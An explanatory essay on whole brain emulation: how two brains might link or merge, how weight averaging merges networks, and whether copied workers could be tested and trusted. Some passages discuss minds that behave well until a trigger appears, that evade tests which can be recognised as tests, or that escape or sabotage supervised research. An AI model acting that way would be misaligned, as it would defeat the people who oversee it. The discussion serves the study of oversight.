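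Engineers working on an emulation would have one advantage, since they could read every neuron at the boundary of the old part and run the new part beside it until the outputs agreed. But agreement on the day of the operation wouldn't be enough. Ines's cortex would go on changing, unlike the fixed patterns in Roeder and colleagues' study, so a replacement hippocampus would have to change with it. A hippocampus copied from somebody else could presumably learn, but it would start out adapted to that person's cortex.

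### Letting two brains learn each other's signals

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) propose that brains could do the translating themselves. Their plan uses an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex that would become part of a person's mind. Two people could then connect their exocortices. If both people were emulations, connecting their neurons would need no surgery, and the connection might not differ in any important way from one within a single brain.

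The proposal relies on a theory of attention called biased competition. Suppose Ines looks at a smudged label that could read "hydralazine", a drug for blood pressure, or "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine. Neurons that represent the two readings compete, and the signal from her eyes supports both about equally. Signals from other areas of cortex, such as those representing the patient's diagnosis, determine which reading wins. The winning reading then influences competitions elsewhere in her cortex, until much of it represents the same drug.

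Suppose one of these outside signals comes from a doctor who has just examined the patient. At first Ines's brain can't interpret it. But if the same signal keeps arriving when the label turns out to read "hydralazine", her synapses will change so that her brain treats the signal as evidence for that reading. Nobody has to work out what each of the doctor's neurons represents. Sotala and Valpola expect this learning to take at least days and more likely months or years. For emulations running at a thousand times human speed, a year of learning would take less than nine hours. Sotala and Valpola also imagine a standard interface that each person would learn once. Strangers who had learned it could then connect immediately, just as strangers who share a language can talk.

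An exocortex would be practical only if most of the cortex runs on variations of one algorithm, because engineers would otherwise have to copy hundreds. Sotala and Valpola cite experiments in which surgeons redirected nerves from a young animal's eyes to the part of its cortex that normally handles sound, and that part developed visual responses. They also cite people who learned to see through a display that presses patterns on the tongue. These cases show that living cortex can learn to use unfamiliar signals, as a link would require. They are weaker evidence that engineers could build a compatible extension, because real cortex did the learning each time. The odd synapses and slow chemical processes that Byrnes describes are reasons to doubt that the cortex is so uniform. A link between emulations needs no artificial cortex, but it would still depend on accurate update rules, since the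 two brains would have to learn each other's signals.

### How much connection a unified mind needs

Sotala and Valpola think that joining two brains would resemble reversing a split-brain operation. The two hemispheres communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres, which surgeons sometimes cut to control epilepsy. In a classic test, a split-brain patient sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right, and neither hemisphere combines them into "hot dog". The left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, receives only "dog", so the patient reports seeing "dog". When asked to use the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, to draw what they saw, the patient draws a fire.

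In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared a patient known as BT, whose corpus callosum had been cut except for about a centimetre at the back, with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. In one task, an experimenter touched a blindfolded patient's finger and the patient had to indicate the same place on the other hand. BT was right 10 times out of 10. The other three were right 3 times out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3, although they did well when they could answer with the hand that had been touched. One of them insisted that she felt nothing when given an object to hold in her left hand, even though she could locate touches on that hand perfectly.

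The team had expected BT to share only visual information between his hemispheres, because the surviving fibres normally carry signals from visual areas, but he showed no disconnection on any task. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, by Santander, Bekir and colleagues, also reports brain scans that showed widespread coordination between the hemispheres in patients who had kept some of these fibres, but not in those who had lost them all.

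The tests were short, and only one patient in Bekir and colleagues' study, BT, had a remnant this small. Earlier patients with similar remnants had trouble with some tasks, but doctors had tested several of them within months of surgery, while BT had had about six years to adapt. His remnant may also have been larger than some of theirs. Yair Pinto and colleagues had reported that patients with no corpus callosum left could respond with either hand to things seen on either side. Bekir and colleagues found no sign of this in their three such patients, and suspect that in Pinto's patients one hemisphere was picking up outward cues from the other.

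BT's case suggests that a link could work with far fewer connections than a whole corpus callosum has. But even his remnant presumably contains millions of fibres, compared with the 96 electrodes in an implant that Sotala and Valpola cite. His hemispheres had also worked together through an intact callosum for 22 years before the operation, so they could already use each other's signals. Ines's and the doctor's brains would have to learn to do this from scratch.

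### Sending signals between brains

Deadwyler, Berger and colleagues (2013), in *Donor/recipient enhancement of memory in rat hippocampus*, tested whether activity from one rat's brain can help another's without a long period of learning. In their task, a rat presses one of two levers, waits, and then has to press the other. "Donor" rats had practised with long waits, while "recipient" rats knew the levers but had never had to remember for more than about three seconds. A donor and a recipient worked at the same time in separate chambers. When a donor's hippocampus produced the kind of activity that usually led to a correct answer, the researchers sent an equivalent pattern of pulses to matching places in the recipient's hippocampus.

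After waits of 8 to 16 seconds, the five recipients did significantly better with the pulses than without them, though not as well as fully trained rats. Scrambled patterns didn't help, nor did the right pattern delivered three seconds late. The patterns from two donors were very similar, so rats may share a code for this task at the coarse scale that a few electrodes can detect.

However, the message was only "left" or "right", and the recipient had just pressed the same lever, so the pulses may have strengthened a memory the rat was already forming instead of supplying one. Sending the "left" pattern to a rat that had pressed the right lever would be a harder test.

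People have sent messages from brain to brain without matching their neurons. The magazine Guernica describes an experiment that sent "hola" and "ciao" 4,800 miles from one person's brain to another's. The researchers gave each letter a binary code, and for each digit the receiver either saw a brief flash or didn't. This is closer to Morse code than to sharing a thought, and each greeting took more than an hour.

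Hanson suggests in *The Age of Em* that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds if matching brain areas were in matching states of activity. This should be easiest for copies of one person, because every neuron in one copy has a known counterpart in the other. If engineers copied the activity in part of one Ines's brain into the same part of another's, the second Ines might briefly have something like the first one's thought. To do this between Ines and the doctor, they would first have to discover which patterns of activity correspond. In either case, the method would reveal only current activity, not the memories stored in synapses. As two copies learned different things, the same activity would also come to mean something slightly different to each.

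### What would happen to two identities

Sotala and Valpola expect a direct connection between two brains to produce one mind with a single focus of attention, because a biological brain doesn't seem able to support several. They think exocortices could allow several streams of thought to run at once and share one memory. In their example, Albert and Bob merge into "Albob", who remembers doing what each of them did and may well feel that he is both. Under some theories of personal identity he would be right, while under others he would be a new person and Albert and Bob would be gone.

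They also think competition could favour mergers. Merged minds would share knowledge quickly and couldn't betray each other, so minds willing to lose their separate identities might outcompete others. In the most extreme case, minds would share nearly all their knowledge and differ only in their basic goals.

That outcome is possible only if knowledge can move between minds without taking values with it, which Sotala and Valpola list as an open question. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says it is far from obvious that a large mind's values can easily be separated from its other parts. The language models that learned to write insecure code and began praising dictators lend his doubt some support. If the doctor absorbed Ines's memories of nearly killing a patient, he would probably acquire some of her caution too. That might make him a better doctor, but the transfer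 would no longer be of knowledge alone.

The closest human case may be Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects one twin's thalamus to the other's. In 2011 the journalist Susan Dominus reported in the *New York Times Magazine* that each seemed to sense some of what the other saw and tasted, yet they had different temperaments and liked different foods. Scientists have published little controlled testing of the twins, and the link between them doesn't run directly from cortex to cortex, as Sotala and Valpola's would. Still, the case is a reason to doubt that shared sensation is enough to turn two people into one.

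### Combining two copies

Merging would be useful for Hanson's short-lived copies, or spurs. He estimates that they cut the cost of a task by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends. The copy of Ines who had noticed a dangerous prescribing habit by 11:55 would have less reason to object to ending if her memories of the morning could be merged into those of the Ines who carried on.

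In the same post, Hanson warns that when copies adapt to different tasks, "there may be no easy way to merge their minds" into one containing all the adaptations. He says the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each task than a copy specialized for it. He cites no experiment for either possibility.

Artificial networks provide the nearest test, because researchers often merge two by averaging their weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. A network with two weights shows when this works. Let x be how far a dose is above or below the usual one, and let the network's concern about it be:

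max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

With weights of 1 and −1, the first unit responds to doses that are too high and the second to doses that are too low. A dose 10 milligrams off in either direction produces a concern of 10. Suppose one copy of this network then learns to produce more concern for high doses, and another copy learns to produce more for low ones. A third network learns the original task from scratch, but its two units end up in the opposite order.

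| Network | w₁ | w₂ | Concern at 10 mg too high | Concern at 10 mg too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared ancestor | 1 | −1 | 10 | 10 |
| Copy A | 1.2 | −1 | 12 | 10 |
| Copy B | 1 | −1.4 | 10 | 14 |
| Average of A and B | 1.1 | −1.2 | 11 | 12 |
| Ancestor plus both changes | 1.2 | −1.4 | 12 | 14 |
| Independent network | −1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of ancestor and independent network | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

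The ancestor and the independent network behave identically, but averaging their weights produces a network that responds the same way to every dose. If an engineer first swaps the independent network's two units, its weights match the ancestor's, and averaging preserves the behavior. Copies A and B need no swap because their units still correspond. Averaging them keeps half of what each learned, while adding both sets of changes to the ancestor keeps all of it. But if A had raised the first weight to 1.2 and B had lowered it to 0.8, adding the changes would return the weight to 1 and erase what both had learned.

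*Model Merging* (2026) explains that reordering the units in a layer leaves a network's behaviour unchanged as long as the next layer's connections move with them. A layer of only ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and larger networks have many more because the possibilities multiply from layer to layer. Averaging works most easily for networks that share their starting weights and the first part of their training. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes a 2020 finding that networks trained separately from the same partly trained state can be averaged. It also describes a later conjecture that independently trained networks usually can be too, once somebody finds the right order for their units.

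Matching isn't always necessary. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that when the layers are wide enough, simply averaging independently trained networks produces one about as accurate as the originals. But accuracy doesn't prove that the merged network has combined what the originals learned. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) studies merged networks in which the two original computations run almost independently. If something similar happened when two copies of Ines were merged, the result might pass both copies' tests while containing two sets of habits that never influenced each other.

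### How far this applies to copies of Ines

Two copies of one emulation resemble copies A and B. They start with the same neurons in the same places, and their shared training includes a human life up to the scan. Merging them after a day apart should therefore be much easier than merging Ines with the doctor.

Brains also contain loops, which can make averaging risky even when the neurons match. In the two-neuron loop described earlier, activity persisted both when the gains were 2 and 2 and when they were 1 and 4. Averaging these gives gains of 1.5 and 3, which multiply the activity by 1.125 on each trip around the loop. After fifty trips it would be about 360 times as strong, unless something else restrained it. The effect is much smaller when the copies differ less. If one copy had gains of 2 and 2 and the other had 2.1 and about 1.9, so that both loops still balanced, averaging would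 strengthen the activity by only about 3% over fifty trips. Merging copies often, before they had grown far apart, would therefore be safer than waiting a year.

Merging two copies that had run separately for weeks would raise a further problem, because brains grow and prune connections. If one copy had a synapse that the other lacked, engineers would have to decide whether to keep it, drop it or include it at half strength. The copies' new memories might also interfere with each other. Sheena Josselyn's group has found in mice that the neurons most excitable at the time of an event tend to store the memory of it. Two copies started from one saved state would have the same excitable neurons, so they might store their first new memories in many of the same cells, even if those memories were of different events.

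Copies that have adapted to different tasks are even harder to merge. Suppose one copy spends a year in an emergency department and learns to dispense at once, while the other spends it on a cancer ward and learns to check everything three times. Hanson's warning implies that an average of the two might be too slow for the first job and too careless for the second. If each habit depended on connections that were active only in its own setting, a merged Ines might keep both. Nobody knows how often brains store habits this separately.

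Owners could avoid the problem by having one copy do both jobs in turn. Her own update rules would then fit what she learned in the second job around what she had learned in the first. At a thousand times human speed, an extra twelve-hour shift would take 43 seconds.

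## Whether emulated workers could be predicted and trusted

A hospital that put a thousand copies of Ines to work would depend on one person's character for all their work. Before letting them run its pharmacies, it would want to predict what they would do when a mistake could kill somebody, and to know that they would do the same when nobody was watching.

### A known person, saved and tested

The hospital would start with a good deal of evidence about Ines. Her colleagues have watched her work for twenty years, and her motives are ordinary. She wants her patients to live and hates being wrong. In her talk, Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" compared with AI. Her conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, suggests using existing knowledge of human psychology to choose whom to copy and to design institutions that reward emulations for behaving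 well. People could do both before the first emulation existed. She also reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI, though none of them had an emulation to study.

Shulman adds that an employer could test copies of an emulated worker, which is impossible with living people. The hospital would save Ines's state one morning and start many copies from it. Some would take long psychological tests and others would face staged emergencies and temptations, while engineers watched what happened inside the software. Every copy starts with the same loyalties, so the test results also apply to the next copy the hospital starts, until that copy's own experiences change it. The hospital would delete each copy before that happened and start a new one.

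Testing normally changes the person who takes the test. After one fake emergency, the living Ines would suspect the next one. A fresh copy of her would have no memory of the earlier test, and because all its sensations come from software, a staged emergency could look exactly like a real one. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report that Shulman co-wrote, argues that testers of any artificial mind, if at least as able as their subject, would know which clues might reveal a test and could remove them.

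Salamon would also restrict what each copy does. She imagines testing one person repeatedly from the same starting point, then placing copies in carefully defined roles, so that the group is more predictable than the individuals in it. A copy of Ines that can only approve, query or reject a prescription has far fewer ways to do harm than one that can also order drugs and write to patients. Salamon compares this to the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and admits the comparison is unpleasant.

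### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the copies face 3,000 staged prescriptions, each dangerous in a different way, and catch them all. If they really miss dangerous prescriptions at a rate p, and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So at 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n.

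Ines's own career gives only a limited guarantee of her reliability. At 300 prescriptions a shift and 220 shifts a year, she would have checked 1.32 million in twenty years. If one in 5,000 was dangerous, she saw about 264 dangerous prescriptions. Even if she caught them all, the true rate at which she misses dangerous prescriptions could be as high as 1.1%.

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures if a million copies each face one such situation |
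|---|---|---|
| 264 (Ines's career) | 1.1% | 11,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A failure rate that would be excellent in one pharmacist could still mean a thousand mistakes among a million copies.

More trials would help, but they would be expensive with early emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the computing cost of an hour of emulated work at $8,000 to $40,000, so 3,000 one-hour trials would cost between $24 million and $120 million. On the same estimates, nobody could run a million copies at that stage, because they would need about 20 billion advanced AI chips, 200 times the world stock that the memo's author expects at the end of 2027. If hardware became cheap enough for a million copies to work, three million one-hour trials would take only as much computing as those copies use in three hours.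 The cost of testing would then matter much less than whether the trials were independent.

### Why reruns add little and copies fail together

A computer program that starts from the same state and receives the same input gives the same output, unless it contains a source of randomness. Running one saved copy of Ines through the same scenario 3,000 times would then give the same result every time.

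An emulation might include random events, such as synapses that sometimes fail to release their neurotransmitter. Reruns would then show how often Ines, in that exact state, fails in that exact scenario, but they would say little about other scenarios. Suppose the testers write 30 scenarios and run each one 100 times with different random events. If the results of any two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the number of independent trials they are worth is roughly:

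3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59

Even if no run failed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, fifty times the limit that testers would calculate if they treated every run as independent. Adding new scenarios would lower the 5% limit much faster than adding more runs of the same scenarios.

The same correlation affects the copies at work. If a million different pharmacists each failed independently 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 would fail on any given occasion, and the number would rarely be far from that. Copies started from one saved state and shown the same misleading label could all read it correctly or all misread it. The average number of failures might be the same, but a hospital can plan more easily for a thousand separate errors than for a small chance of a million at once.

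Having copies check each other's work would also be a mistake. If two pharmacists each miss 1% of dangerous prescriptions, and their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% get past both. Two identical copies looking at the same screen would miss the same 1%. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends a majority vote among minds with slightly different histories. This reduces random errors but doesn't correct an error they all inherited. If three copies each judge wrongly 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time.

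The hospital could ask someone other than Ines to check her copies. But if the checker were also an emulation built from the same cell models, a flaw in those models, such as the slight skew in serotonin that Yudkowsky imagines, could affect the checker too.

### Situations that no test contains

The 3/n limit applies only to situations like those in the tests. After testing Ines with three thousand smudged labels and wrong doses, testers would still know little about what she would do if the hospital's owners ordered her to ration a drug by patients' income, or if she realised that her copies controlled a whole country's medicine supply. The testers could stage both situations, but they would have to think of them in advance.

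Testers cannot stage some situations even when they know about them. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the factors of a very large number. Anyone shown the factors can check them by multiplying, but the testers may have no computer that can find them. A disloyal mind could behave perfectly until somebody showed it the right factors, and no test would expose it. Ines is unlikely to have such a plan, but a long life raises the same difficulty. To test how she would treat patients after thirty years as an emulation, the testers would have to run her for thirty years.

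The report suggests supervising a mind whenever it meets something that no test could have included, or inspecting its internal activity for signs of disloyalty. Supervision would suit a pharmacy, where a copy could refer unusual cases to a person. Inspection would require recognizing disloyalty in a pattern of spikes, which nobody knows how to do.

### Replacing copies before they change

*AGI and Lock-in* also lists things that can change people's values, including hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, new information and new arguments. An emulation's owners could prevent hunger and ageing, but an emulated pharmacist would still have colleagues and learn things.

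The benefit of replacement depends on the kind of drift. If one of Ines's traits changed at random by about 0.1% a day, after a year it would typically be 1.9% from where it began. If her work instead reduced the trait by 0.1% every day, she would lose 31% of it in a year. Starting a fresh copy each morning would limit either kind of drift to about 0.1%.

Shulman points out that replacement could also raise output. People's performance varies with tiredness, boredom and distraction, so owners could save an emulation at its best moment and run a fresh copy of that state for each short task. He thinks this might multiply output several times over on tasks shorter than about an hour.

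The drawback is that a fresh copy has learned nothing since the save. If yesterday's Ines noticed one doctor's dangerous prescribing habit, today's Ines wouldn't know about it. Yesterday's Ines could leave a note, but if she had taken an unfair dislike to the doctor, she would pass that on too. The notes would also grow longer every month as new drugs came into use. For long tasks, Shulman suggests letting a copy learn what it needs and then saving it again. The hospital would have to test the new state too, since the learning might have changed more than her knowledge of drugs.

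*AGI and Lock-in* suggests several safeguards for work that needs long experience. Copies with less experience could supervise the experienced one and approve each important step. Before a serious decision, the institution could start several copies from the original state, give each the same facts in a different order, and compare their conclusions. If Ines trusted a new drug only when she read the manufacturer's trial first, her conclusion would depend on the reading order. A very cautious institution could stop its workers from considering any information or argument that seemed to change their values. That might preserve a small set of rules, but a pharmacist who never heard about newly discovered side effects would be dangerous to patients even if she remained loyal.

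### Loyal groups or good contracts

Replacement works smoothly only if copies agree to it. Shulman expects members of the self-sacrificing superorganisms he describes to agree, and argues that some people already have suitable values. For example, a soldier who would die for her country might be willing to die a hundred million times if other copies of her carried on her projects.

He thinks even a selfish person might create such a group. Suppose Ines is about to be copied and cares equally about the two people she will become. A quarrel between them would harm someone she cares about, so she has a reason to accept training that makes each copy care about the other.

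Without such training, copies with identical values may still want incompatible things, because people's goals are partly about themselves. If two copies of Ines both want to spend Sunday with her sister, they have the same desire, but only one can satisfy it. Tests of each copy's loyalty to the hospital could easily miss this, and testers would have to stage a conflict between copies to see it.

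In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that strong loyalty would have greater drawbacks than Shulman allows. Evolution and culture have long shaped human minds to fit into loyal teams. He implies that if further loyalty had no drawbacks, it would probably have developed already, so he expects extra loyalty to reduce something else, such as mental agility. He also observes that values match closely within one brain, less closely within a family or a firm, and less again within a nation. This suggests that values become harder to keep aligned as a group grows, and that detecting and correcting differences between many specialised copies could take substantial resources. Using only brief copies of one central emulation would avoid those differences but sharply reduce innovation.

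He thinks contracts and property could provide most of the benefits more cheaply. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land produced too little, and they managed without shared devotion to anything. An emulation could agree, before anyone created it, that it would begin with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop copies of other people from robbing or enslaving them. Extending those rights to dealings within a clan would add little expense.

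Hanson's objection is especially strong in the highly competitive market that Shulman describes. If devotion made a clan's members think 5% more slowly, it would have to save at least that much in supervision and disputes. But contracts work best when someone can detect and punish a breach. A copy that earns just enough to stay running has little to lose, and it would be hard to prove in court that it checked a prescription less carefully than Ines would have. A clan's reputation might discourage visible misconduct, but a patient would still prefer a pharmacist who cared.

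Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to coordinate, but he doesn't think it follows that they would form groups spanning a whole civilisation. The two men agree that employers would use many copies of the same few people, but disagree about how far those copies would need to share their aims. Nobody can yet measure what a human mind would lose by being made more loyal.

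### How much of the source's record survives alteration

All these arrangements are easier to trust when the copies are unaltered, because the more their owners change them, the less anyone can predict what they will do from Ines's past behaviour.

| Copy | What Ines's record still supports | What needs fresh evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Her conduct in the kinds of situation she met before the scan | Life among copies, unusual power, years of new experience |
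| Tweaked to be calmer with colleagues | Memories, skills and habits that the tweak leaves alone | Anything the tweak might affect, such as her response to her own mistakes |
| Heavily altered by a long search for speed | A rough idea of where its habits came from | Almost everything, including whether it still cares about patients |

One way to put numbers on this is to give each of the 264 dangerous prescriptions in her record a weight w, from 0 if it has no bearing on the copy to 1 if it counts as much as a new test. If the copy then passes 300 new tests, its highest plausible failure rate is roughly:

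3 / (300 + 264w)

This is 0.53% for an exact copy (w = 1). It would be 0.69% for a tweaked copy with a weight of 0.5, and 1% for a heavily altered one with a weight of 0. The weights are judgements, and tests of likeness can support the claim that a copy is exact but can't prove it.

The altered copy could make up the difference with 264 more tests, which would take less than a day. The variety of the original record would be harder to replace. Nobody designed those prescriptions, and Ines handled them without suspecting a test, sometimes when she was tired, in a hurry or angry. Her record also includes everything else she did in twenty years, such as how she behaved when a mistake was her own fault.

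The hospital could recover some of this evidence for a tweaked copy by running it beside an untouched one. If both behaved alike in everything except their manner towards junior doctors, most of her record would probably still apply. The hospital would have reason to test for more than the intended effect, since the volunteers' antidepressant left their memory intact but changed how they responded to being wrong.

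A heavily altered copy would also have survived many rounds of selection, which makes its test results weaker evidence that it is reliable. Suppose the company that bred Ines for speed has 1,000 variants, and each misses 1% of dangerous prescriptions. About 49 of them would pass 300 tests without a mistake by luck alone. If the company sold one of those 49, its perfect score would not show that it was any safer than the other variants. Buyers would need to test it again on cases not used in the selection.

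### Using emulations that nobody trusts

The first useful emulations might be in this third group from the start. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that they might loosely resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" whose makers had gradually altered them to perform better. A business or state that waited for stable, humane emulations could fall far behind a rival that did not. He asks whether people could use untrustworthy emulations, under guard, to develop trustworthy ones sooner.

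Trustworthy emulations could do anything a team of human developers could, and do it a hundred times faster on hardware a hundred times better. Untrustworthy ones might try to escape or sabotage the project, so people would have to check their work, and that checking would not speed up as hardware improved. Shulman argues that supervised emulations could still speed up the research a great deal.

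The emulations' speed hardly matters once checking their results takes most of the time. Suppose a project would take human researchers ten years. Emulations at a hundred times human speed would finish it in about five weeks. If people then needed a year to check the results, the whole project would take 13 months, about nine times faster than people alone. If the checking took only five weeks, the project would be 50 times faster.

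The finished product, a model of a human mind, matters most and would be the hardest part to check. A saboteur could damage it by altering one number in the formula for strengthening synapses, and reviewers might take the wrong number for an honest mistake or not notice it at all. Reviewers could compare each formula with measurements from living cells and have emulations of different people derive it separately. Two copies of one saboteur would be a poor check on each other because both might choose the same false number without communicating.

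### Emulations compared with AI systems

Saving, testing and replacing workers would work at least as well with AI systems as with emulations. Most of the proposals in *AGI and Lock-in* are about AI, and the report favours newly designed systems over emulations on the grounds that designers could control their goals more fully. The methods in Shulman's 2010 paper therefore give employers no special reason to prefer an emulation, and any such reason would have to depend on the person it copies.

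The 2026 memo expresses doubt that this person adds much. It argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model, and that by the time emulations exist, researchers will have put far more work into designing and testing AI systems. It isn't obvious that people are as trustworthy, and even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike a human life. An imperfect copy could be much worse, and the author thinks it quite possible that uploading would produce somebody "effectively drunk or insane".

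Some of this advantage comes from practice, because engineers have studied language models for years and have never had an emulation to study. They could read every number in an emulation too. In OpenAI's models, a feature grew stronger before any misconduct appeared, but nobody has a similar warning sign for a human brain. Finding such a sign might be easier in an emulation than in a living person, because researchers could repeat the same experiment on identical copies.

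One reason to trust an emulation is that people know a great deal about how humans behave when they are tempted, frightened or in charge of others. Some of that knowledge is discouraging, but it covers far more kinds of situation than any set of tests. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledged in 2023 that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling humans, but expected that enough work could reverse this. An employer choosing between an exact copy of Ines and a new AI system might reasonably trust the copy more in a situation nobody had foreseen. The copy's advantage would shrink if the AI system built up a long record over years of use.

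That advantage would be smallest for a faulty or heavily altered copy. Its makers could no longer rely on human psychology to predict its behavior, and they would have studied it for much less time than AI developers study their systems. Such a copy could easily be less predictable than either Ines or the AI.

### The same methods in a ruler's hands

A saved state keeps the loyalties it had when it was saved, and testers can select for whatever they want. The hospital could stage an order to give a patient a fatal dose and keep the state in which Ines refuses, but a dictator could stage the same order and keep a state in which somebody obeys. Salamon jokes in her talk that Big Brother could restart people from disk to keep their goals the way he liked them.

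Shulman takes seriously the possibility that a government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies that shared one ideology, replace each one before it had time to change its mind, and assign a copy to watch every resident. He notes that these copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but could also make a tyranny permanent.

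Regimes have often fallen because soldiers or security forces joined a rebellion or refused to stop one. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that loyal artificial staff would remove that danger for a ruler. A dictator who could be emulated, or whose staff stored a record of his values, might also avoid the problem of succession. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Caplan, Hanson's critic, who argues that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites an analysis by Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, loyal guards would do more to keep a dictator in power than a longer life would.

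Private owners could abuse the methods too. *A world of competing human emulations*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes the objection that people could run servers full of emulations and do whatever they liked to them undetected. Democracies are stable partly because citizens could rise up against a bad government. Governments might come to neglect the rights of emulations, which could not rise up while running on somebody else's server. Hanson's contracts would do little to protect a worker whose owner could switch off any copy that tried to complain.

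Groups that accept the loss of their members could also be dangerous to their neighbours. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but the attacker would lose 90% of its own people in retaliation. That would be a disaster for a nation of people who want to live, but a superorganism might see it as routine, because it could rebuild its hardware and restore its lost members from saved states.

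His main safeguard uses saved states to enforce treaties. Rival powers would each contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would run inside a program whose code everybody could read. The inspectors would examine the same evidence, and each could independently warn the outside world of a violation. Their messages would be public and too short to conceal secret information. Regularly returning the inspectors to their saved states would erase any secrets they had learned, so a country could admit them without revealing its defences to its rivals. The plan needs at least two powers that distrust each other and are strong enough to insist on inspection. If a single ruler already controlled every server, nobody else could force an inspection.
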